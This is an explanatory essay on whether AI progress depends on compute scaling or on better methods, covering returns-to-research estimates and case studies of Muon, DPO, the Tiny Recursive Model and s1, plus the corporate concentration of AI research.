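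Beren Millidge also sees signs that better methods are contributing more than they did from 2022 to 2024, when labs mostly increased model size and data. His examples include reinforcement learning and new network designs from DeepSeek and Google.

### Scaling as an easy gain

Scaling may be the largest easy gain so far. At first, researchers could test fairly cheaply whether models kept improving as they got bigger. Once they knew that models did, labs could improve theirs repeatedly without a new idea each time, although this cost far more than the early tests.

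Discovering that larger training runs would be worth paying for was a research finding, even though a lab that then pays ten times as much for a better model is buying the improvement. A more serious problem for this view is that nobody in 2019 could be sure how long the trend would continue.

If scaling was an easy gain, labs were collecting it when they bought more chips, so it is misleading to treat money for machines as money that failed to go into research. But the spending is weak evidence of how many other easy gains remain. All these studies measure methods that people have already found and used. They can show that most known changes to the Transformer were small, but not whether researchers have overlooked a large one.

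More compute can also make good methods easier to recognise. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at 2026 scale, because the Transformer's advantage is so large there. But larger trials also cost more, so this does not show whether new methods are getting more expensive to find.

### How long compute can keep growing

Frontier labs can't expand their computing capacity faster than the rest of the industry indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If both labs grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's total kept tripling each year, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Other labs would also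 be competing for compute, so the remaining capacity would run out sooner.

The world total may also grow more slowly than that. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same pace. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year and the two labs' computing power grew fourfold, the labs' share would rise from 20% to 100% in less than three and a half years.

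After that, the labs could keep up fourfold growth only if the whole industry grew as fast. Epoch AI calculates that investment would have to more than double every year, even though chips keep delivering more computing per dollar. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $16 trillion in 2031, about 14% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

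If spending stopped rising, progress would slow but not stop. Suppose the amount of compute added has been growing 2.5-fold each year, and spending then stays flat. A dollar buys about 30% more compute every year, so the world's total would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, ignoring old chips that companies retire. A tenfold increase in training compute takes about 20 months at the historical growth rate of 4.1 times a year, but would take nearly six years at 1.5 times a year. Measured progress in methods would also slow, to the extent that it comes from the Transformer's growing advantage.

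Each tenfold increase in compute may also improve a model less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a formula in which ten times as much compute removes 30% of a model's avoidable loss, the amount above the minimum possible. If the avoidable loss starts at 1.0, three tenfold increases reduce it by 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. They conclude that the biggest spenders will eventually have little advantage over developers with small budgets, who also benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. They are less sure that this applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, because a model trained that way can learn things that are not in human text.

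Labs also have to share their compute with users. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A lab short of compute could still train a larger model by cutting back on experiments. If final training runs take a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, raising their share to half would make them five times as large. The lab could do this only once, and it would have to cut its other research computing by nearly half.

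## Are better methods getting more expensive to find?

Better methods for AI are probably getting more expensive to find, because each gain seems to take more research than the last. The same is true of most fields, and large gains may still remain. How quickly the cost rises matters more than whether it rises, and estimates of that rate for AI vary widely.

### More researchers for the same progress

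*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. In every case, effort was rising and researchers were becoming less productive. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

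Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^−β × I^λ

- A is the level of technology. For AI it is usually efficiency, so A is 3 if a model needs a third as much compute as in the starting year to do equally well.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising, which makes the left side its growth rate.
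- I is the research input at that moment, such as the number of researchers.
- λ is how much more research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, unless research input rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

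The ratio λ/β, or r, measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research the field has ever done. If r is 2, doubling that total makes methods four times as efficient.

When research input (I) and efficiency (A) both grow at constant rates, the rising input must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. This means λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A, so r, or λ/β, is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I.

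Whatever the value of r, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, by a factor of 2^(1/r). That factor is 4 if r is 0.5, 2 if r is 1, and about 1.4 if r is 2.

Most people who estimate r for AI care about whether it is above 1, because they want to know what would happen if AI systems did all the research. A fixed stock of chips could then run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubled. Progress would accelerate if r were above 1, because the next doubling would take less than twice as much research, and would slow if r were below 1. The threshold matters less while people do the research, because labs can make up for low returns by raising their budgets.

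### Counting staff or counting compute

Suppose efficiency triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If research input doubles each year, r is about 1.6. If research input quadruples, which is two doublings, r is about 0.8. Two people who agree on how fast AI is improving could therefore disagree about whether automated research will accelerate, with one citing the first figure and the other citing the second.

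Real data leave room for disagreement because research can be counted in different ways. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on compute by about 3.7. They used a roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a much broader count, in which research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only 23% a year. The table shows r for each way of counting research, assuming that efficiency triples each year.

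| Research input | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23× | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff, from press reports | 1.7× | 2.1 |
| OpenAI's staff, from Ho and Whitfill | 2.3× | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute combined | 3.2× | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3.7× | 0.85 |

The combined figure gives compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget. Ho and Whitfill based that share partly on $1 billion of research compute and $700 million of salaries in 2024. If OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, as Denain and Wu estimate, compute's share was nearly 90% and r was about 0.9.

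The right measure of research input depends on what limits research. Most labs probably need both more researchers and more chips, so counting only staff makes r look too high.

### Published estimates

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. For computer vision, they combined a single finding, that efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, with the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They did the same for reinforcement learning and for programs that solve two kinds of mathematical problem. Their data for the open-source chess program Stockfish were much better, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers completed.

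Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers as the research input. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used those estimates to calculate that fully automated research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed as high as estimated and nothing else slowed it down.

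Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for r, based partly on judgment. It starts from estimates like those for computer vision and raises them because they leave out improvements made after pretraining and abilities that earlier models lacked, each of which might double r. It lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because researchers could then no longer keep increasing the number of experiments they run.

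Tadepalli published an estimate in October 2026 that gives most weight to how quickly compute needs fall for running a model, rather than for training one. Tadepalli combines four sources and puts the efficiency gain at about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year, which makes r 1.07.

| Field | Source | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
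| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic problems (SAT) | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Language models, training | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

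The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate cover 95% of the probability, and the others cover 90%. Most of the central estimates are between 0.8 and 2. At 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 2.4 times as much research as the last, and at 2 it takes about 1.4 times as much.

Most of these figures can't show that ideas are getting harder to find, because Erdil and colleagues assumed it by allowing only positive values of β in every case except chess. Chess is better evidence because they had enough data to estimate β itself. Their estimate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.07, so improvements to Stockfish do seem to have become harder to find.

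Chess also shows that dividing one growth rate by another, the method used by Tadepalli and in the table of OpenAI's inputs, can be misleading. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so division gives an r of about 2.4, whereas the fuller analysis gave 0.8. Division works only when both quantities have grown steadily for long enough, and growth in AI since 2022 has probably not been steady.

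### Why the estimates could be wrong

Growth in compute may have produced much of the progress that these estimates attribute to research, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make estimates of r, the returns to research, too high, and Epoch AI concluded that existing estimates are too high for this reason.

One of Tadepalli's four sources shows how large the effect could be. It counts only efficiency gains that are the same at every scale, which came to a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. Dividing that rate by the growth in staff gives an r of only 0.1, which would mean that each doubling of efficiency takes hundreds of times as much research as the one before.

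That is surely too pessimistic. It leaves out better data, and finding the Transformer counts as research even if the discovery became more valuable with scale. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better data in small models between 2019 and 2025, and including it would raise r to about 0.6. Even this may be too low, because the calculation divides gains from earlier years by staff growth since late 2022, which was probably faster than in those earlier years.

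Efficiency may also be rising faster than these estimates assume. Ho's guess of a tenfold gain each year would imply an r of 2.7 if we count only OpenAI's staff. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether automated research would accelerate by itself, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

Research input is just as hard to measure, partly because ideas move between fields. The Transformer's residual connections, which carry a signal past some of the network's layers, owe a lot to work on computer vision. A count of papers about language misses that work, and a count of OpenAI's staff misses the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at the labs, so including universities would raise r. Accounting for coding agents would lower r, because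 they make research input grow faster than headcount.

Even long records may not show how much research contributed to productivity growth. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data on the whole American economy, in which research input grew by about 5.2% a year from 1948 to 2014 and productivity by 1.4%. They put r at about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. But the two series rose so closely together that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not even rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity, though that seems very unlikely. There are far fewer data on AI, so estimates for it are likely to be limited in the same way.

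It is also unclear whether people can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, people and compute were good substitutes, so a lab short of chips could compensate by hiring. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, the two were strong complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

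The difference matters for anyone hoping to find better methods by adding researchers alone. Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case, in which more researchers always help but compute accounts for two-thirds of the growth in research input. If compute stayed fixed, the returns to adding researchers would be only a third of r, which for language models means about 0.6 instead of 1.9. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which people and compute are mild complements, and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30 times.

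These figures are averages over all research. Experiments that need little compute can still lead to some improvements, such as better prompts.

### Falling returns and exhausted returns

Returns to research are falling when each improvement takes more research than the last, and exhausted when more research achieves almost nothing. A field can have falling returns for decades and still advance quickly.

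Computer chips are the best example. The number of components on a chip doubled every two years, or about 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That is nearly five doublings of components for each doubling of researchers, so r was nearly 5. Research therefore had an extraordinarily good return even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Forethought puts r at about 7 for the cost of computing power, though it thinks this may be somewhat too high.

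With falling returns, the speed of progress depends on whether research keeps growing. Suppose r and λ are both 1 and the total research ever done has been doubling every year. Efficiency then doubles every year too. If research budgets stop growing, the next doubling takes about 1.4 years, the one after that 2.9 years, and the third 5.8 years. Someone who looked only at the results might wrongly conclude that the field had run out of ideas, even though flat budgets caused the slowdown.

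Rising costs also don't necessarily make research a worse investment. Doubling training efficiency saves half the cost of the next large run, and the cost of such runs has been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the research needed for each doubling becomes twice as expensive every year, the saving still grows faster than the cost of the research. If it becomes four times as expensive every year, the return on research falls, though the saving could still exceed the cost for some time.

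Returns must eventually run out, since any method can do only so much with a fixed amount of compute. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI systems can do all AI research. That range is based on judgment rather than measurement. One reason to expect large gains is that training such systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood.

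The published values of r are little help here because they average over several years and would barely show a recent fall. They also don't measure the size of individual gains. For example, Stockfish had falling returns, but its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers, who had been testing changes for years, added a small neural network to judge positions.

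## Which cheap ideas have mattered since 2022?

Individual cases can show whether a few people with a small budget can still find something valuable. This section counts a method as a cheap idea if it appeared after November 2022, cost little to find, and either spread widely or had a large measured effect. Four well-known ideas roughly fit: direct preference optimisation, the Muon optimiser, the Tiny Recursive Model and the s1 experiment on reasoning. Their inventors rarely published the full cost of the research, so the size of the experiments is often the best guide to it.

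A cheap discovery is less impressive if it relied on an expensive model that someone else built, if the big labs already knew about it, or if it stops working in large models.

### Training on preferences

Before 2023, developers usually trained a chatbot to give answers people like in two stages. They first trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Then they used reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that got high scores from the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on people's choices between pairs of answers.

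The method comes from rearranging an equation. The older approach looks for a chatbot whose answers score highly without straying too far from those of the model it started as. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal solution, in which the probability of answering question x with y is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, β sets how closely the chatbot must stick to the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

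r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the usual model of human preferences, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that developers can calculate from the two models. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, and β is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance that a person favors the preferred answer, up from 50% before training.

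DPO did as well as the older methods or better, with almost no tuning. The experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the computing was probably cheap by a frontier lab's standards. DPO also works on larger models. The Allen Institute for AI used it to train Olmo 3, including the 32-billion-parameter version, on pairs of better and worse answers.

But DPO requires a capable pretrained model to start from, and it mainly made preference training easier for smaller developers, since the large labs already knew how to do it. It also trains on a fixed set of answers, so it can't replace reinforcement learning in which a model makes new attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed.

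### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text to bring the model's loss on unseen text down to 3.28. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

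Almost anyone with a job can afford to enter the contest. Q Labs, which runs a similar one, says a 47-minute run on eight H100s costs about $12. At that rate, a run in this contest costs $11.50 at the original speed and 37 cents at the speed of March 2026. Trying 1,000 ideas at the original speed would cost $11,500.

Most of the improvement came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to methods that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of earlier work and only 1.6 to new inventions. One contestant made training 30% faster largely by switching to a newly released library. The contest's original program was well behind the state of the art, and much of the early progress was catching up.

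The choice of starting date makes a big difference to how fast the field seems to be moving. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* instead treats the gain as progress since the original GPT-2 in 2019, or only about 1.6-fold a year.

But the contestants kept inventing after they had caught up. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, whereas a third of the later records introduced something new. Some of this work has been useful outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes a January 2026 report that training a model to match the largest GPT-2 costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, and that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of ten in that 600-fold drop.

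Most of the NanoGPT speedrun's tricks may never matter to a frontier lab, with Muon the main exception. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compared the speedrun to a hobbyist's search for better ways to grow E. coli.

### How Muon works

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. The standard one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, based on the size and consistency of its recent corrections. Muon treats the parameters that connect one layer to the next as a single grid of numbers, or matrix. One can split any matrix of proposed adjustments, M, into independent patterns with different strengths:

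M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the patterns, and Σ holds their strengths. Muon drops Σ and applies UVᵀ, so every pattern has the same strength. For example, if the proposed adjustments contain one pattern with a strength of 10 and another with a strength of 0.1, the first would have 100 times the second's weight if applied unchanged, but Muon weights them equally. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it by applying a short polynomial several times.

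Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, reported that their optimiser needed over 30% less training data to reach the same or nearly the same result, and added less than 3% to the running time. The mathematics was not entirely new. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, show that Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, becomes the same rule without its running averages. Muon's inventors found a fast version and showed that it worked, in a contest where anyone could check the result.

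Making Muon work in large models cost more. The Chinese lab Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that it had to shrink the parameters slightly at every step and rescale the adjustments for different parts of the network. Moonshot then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, or about 10²³ in total. At realistic chip speeds and $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $230,000, or 20,000 times the cost of a run in the original contest.

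Moonshot had a strong motive to try Muon. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026). Moonshot used Muon for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and another Chinese lab used it for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5, according to PyTorch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most of the model because training converged faster and was more stable.

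Muon did not depend on anyone's expensive model. But American frontier labs publish so little about their training that they could have been using Muon, or something better, before 2024.

### Does the gain shrink in larger models?

Moonshot estimated that Muon halves the compute needed for a given loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2. Developers of other optimisers have often reported similar gains, so *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW and found that many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast.

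When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser separately, none beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4. The advantage of Muon and its closest rivals shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 at 100 million parameters to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. The larger models trained with Muon did no better on standard tests than those trained with AdamW. Extrapolating the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

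The choice of training settings may explain much of this decline. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for changing the learning rate and similar settings as a network gets wider and deeper. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the settings followed these rules, but quickly disappeared when they did not.

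Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore erase a new optimiser's entire advantage or produce a false one.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also found a stable gain from Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the two optimizers' curves of loss against compute were nearly parallel.

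Researchers have also kept improving Muon. Hyperball, from June 2026, is one of the year's more promising cheap ideas. Ordinary training controls the size of the parameters indirectly, by shrinking them a little at each step. Hyperball, described in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), instead fixes the overall size of each matrix and of each adjustment to it, so that training changes only the matrix's direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, the gain over AdamW was about 1.1 for plain Muon and 1.2 to 1.3 for Muon with Hyperball. The combination also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but only in a single comparison with hand-chosen settings. Hyperball does not yet have Muon's track record in very large models.

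Khona and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia ran the largest public tests, training models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon kept working well when they increased the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, whereas AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a lab spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, an advantage that a simple count of operations does not measure. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon raised the average coding score from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the average mathematics score from 84.0 to 80.8. The Muon run also used batches twice as large, so the optimiser may not explain all of the difference.

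In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison that used equal amounts of data. But AdamW won on language when both had equal time, because the standard Muon program spent over half of the training time on its own calculations. The tests used small models on a single chip, and better software can greatly reduce the time these calculations take.

The other test is more worrying, because it suggests that Muon's advantage may not last through further training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 small models and then trained them further on mathematics, instructions and music. The Muon models always did better in pretraining. But with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better after the further training, because they learned the new material while forgetting less of the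 old. On one of the tasks, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter in models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 in models with 600 million.

The largest Olmo 3 model used about 170 tokens per parameter, so if this trend continued, AdamW would be the better choice for many real models. Nobody has published such a test on a large model. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that Muon can produce very good models, but not that AdamW would have produced worse ones.

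These results suggest that Muon's gain in pretraining is real and probably between 1.1x and 2x. That is modest compared with the 10x gains people hope for, but it would save between $9 million and $50 million on a $100 million run. Contestants could test the idea for about $12 per attempt.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) did not rely on scale. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained this two-layer network with 7 million parameters to solve puzzles, including those of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. TRM scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder second version, beating several leading language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

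TRM does a lot of computation with few parameters by reusing them. It starts with the question, a first guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad several times, using the question and the current answer, and then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. It repeats this process up to 16 times, giving it many chances to correct early mistakes. Training for ARC-AGI took around three days on four H100s, or about $580 at $2 per chip-hour.

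The idea grew out of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter model with two networks that worked at different speeds. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), replacing them with one shared network raised the score on the first version of ARC-AGI from 40.3% to 44.6%. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites analyses suggesting that the older model's success also came mainly from repetition rather than its hierarchy. Outsiders can quickly check which part of an idea matters when the experiment is small enough.

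*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gave TRM first place among that year's papers. TRM meets the test for low cost and a large measured effect, and it needed no expensive model, but it has not spread as Muon has. It learns to solve particular kinds of puzzle and can't hold a conversation or write a program, so comparing it with a language model is not quite like for like. General-purpose models have since far exceeded its scores.

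TRM's results on puzzles can't show whether the same kind of repetition would help a large general model. If it did, TRM would in hindsight be a very cheap first sign of something important.

### Reasoning on 1,000 examples

Reasoning models are harder to classify because whether their gain was cheap depends on which costs are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind them gave a roughly tenfold gain, far more than Muon did. The central idea, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, is simple.

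OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 that a reasoning model could do better by thinking longer, but did not publish its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. They collected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, each with a worked line of reasoning, and trained an existing model to imitate that reasoning. They also controlled how long the model thought, by cutting it off and making it answer if it went on too long, and by adding the word "Wait" if it started to finish too early. Adding "Wait" often led the model to continue and sometimes to correct itself.

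The resulting model, s1-32B, beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. On one set of problems, forcing it to reason for longer raised its score from 50% to 57%. The final training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Even if the experiments had used 2,000 times as much chip time as the final training, as in the sentence-analysis project that Strubell and colleagues costed, the total would have been only about $28,000.

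But s1 began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained at great expense and given away. For comparison, training the largest Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, about 200,000 times as much as the final s1 run. The worked examples for s1 came from Google's Gemini, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version used examples from DeepSeek R1 instead. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that 1,000 examples were enough because they brought out an ability to reason that was already latent in the pretrained model.

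The result was also less like o1 than it first appeared. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking came from cutting the model's thinking short, which made its performance worse. A graph of score against thinking time slopes upwards whether extra time helps the model or cutting it short hurts it. Models trained with reinforcement learning can use extra time to exceed their earlier best, which is the ability labs wanted.

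s1 is good evidence that reasoning was cheap to copy, but not that it was cheap to discover. DeepSeek R1 is closer to o1's original method because, unlike s1, it used reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning cost much less than pretraining, which made up over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. That comparison leaves out the cost of failed experiments, and R1 came after o1 had shown that there were gains to find.

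Millidge pointed out that reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves one problem in 20, 1,000 attempts give about 50 successes to learn from, but if it solves one in a million, they will almost certainly give none. Reinforcement learning may therefore not have worked much earlier, before scaling had produced better base models. That fits Christiano's expectation that larger models would create new easy gains.

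There could still have been a delay. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, two years before it released o1. If GPT-4 was already good enough for reinforcement learning to work, one of the best-funded labs in the world left a roughly tenfold gain unused for some of that time. Outsiders don't know whether GPT-4 was good enough, or whether OpenAI spent those two years getting the method to work.

The cost of the base model may not matter much to someone looking for the next cheap idea, because good models are free to download and a small group can build on hundreds of millions of dollars of other people's spending. But it does matter to the claim that cheap ideas could replace scaling. DPO and s1 would have been of little use without large pretrained models, and TRM, which didn't use one, solves only puzzles. Muon is the clearest case of an idea that people found cheaply on their own small models and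 that then helped with large ones.

### The missing failures and secrets

These cases show that people still found cheap, useful ideas after spending rose sharply, but they don't show how often cheap projects succeed. METR warns that the speedrun's history includes only successful attempts. The history lists 77 records, but hundreds or thousands of other attempts may have failed.

Whether this kind of research pays depends on how many projects fail for each one that succeeds. If Muon saves a lab $9 million on one large run, that covers 900 failed projects costing $10,000 each in compute. But if each failure also takes a year of a researcher's time, which costs a median of $330,000 according to Cottier and colleagues, the saving covers only about 26. Muon has probably saved more than $9 million across all the models that use it, but most new optimisers save nothing.

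There may, however, be many more easy gains than the public record suggests, because labs keep some good methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1. Some published ideas may also be rediscoveries. If a frontier lab had been using its own version of Muon for years, the public version helped its competitors catch up but did little to advance the frontier. Other ideas are public but easy to miss. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that many of the contest's later improvements had appeared only in its code.

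Cheap experiments also favour ideas that work in small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found no method in the speedrun that clearly becomes much more valuable with scale, as the Transformer does. Contestants would have discarded any method that helped only in large models, a problem Gundlach and colleagues warned about for small trials in general.

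## Does spending on scale crowd out new ideas?

Spending on scale probably crowds out some new ideas, but nobody has measured how many. It may make chips too expensive for universities, and high pay may draw researchers into labs that mostly work on products. New ideas may also have to beat mature systems in large tests before anyone takes them seriously, and managers may prefer the predictable returns of scaling. There are good data on how far companies dominate AI, but much less on what researchers would have tried otherwise.

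### Companies' share of AI research

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports data that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in 2023. At ten leading conferences, the share of papers with a co-author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Across 20 standard tests, companies had the leading model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022, counting models they built with universities.

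Companies still dominate model building much more than published research. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, credits companies with 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities with one. But universities wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11% for companies. Even on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from academic institutions and 1,425 from companies.

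### Have research topics narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, identified the AI research among 1.84 million arXiv papers and sorted it into topics by the words in the abstracts. One of their measures squares each topic's share and adds up the results, so a higher sum means the field is more concentrated. Ten equal topics give 0.10. If one topic grows to 55% and the other nine shrink to 5% each, the sum rises to 0.325. By this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017.

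Klinger and colleagues also found that company research was less diverse than other research in samples of equal size. Companies wrote more about advertising, recommendations and hardware, and less about health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. But when they compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each published, the gap reached conventional statistical significance in only five of 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so corporate ownership can't be the whole explanation.

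In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers into 150 topics. Inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, which they suggest may be because deep learning overshadowed everything else. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity was still growing in the five years after 2012. Both groups found that the field stopped broadening, but they disagree on when, and both sets of data end before ChatGPT.

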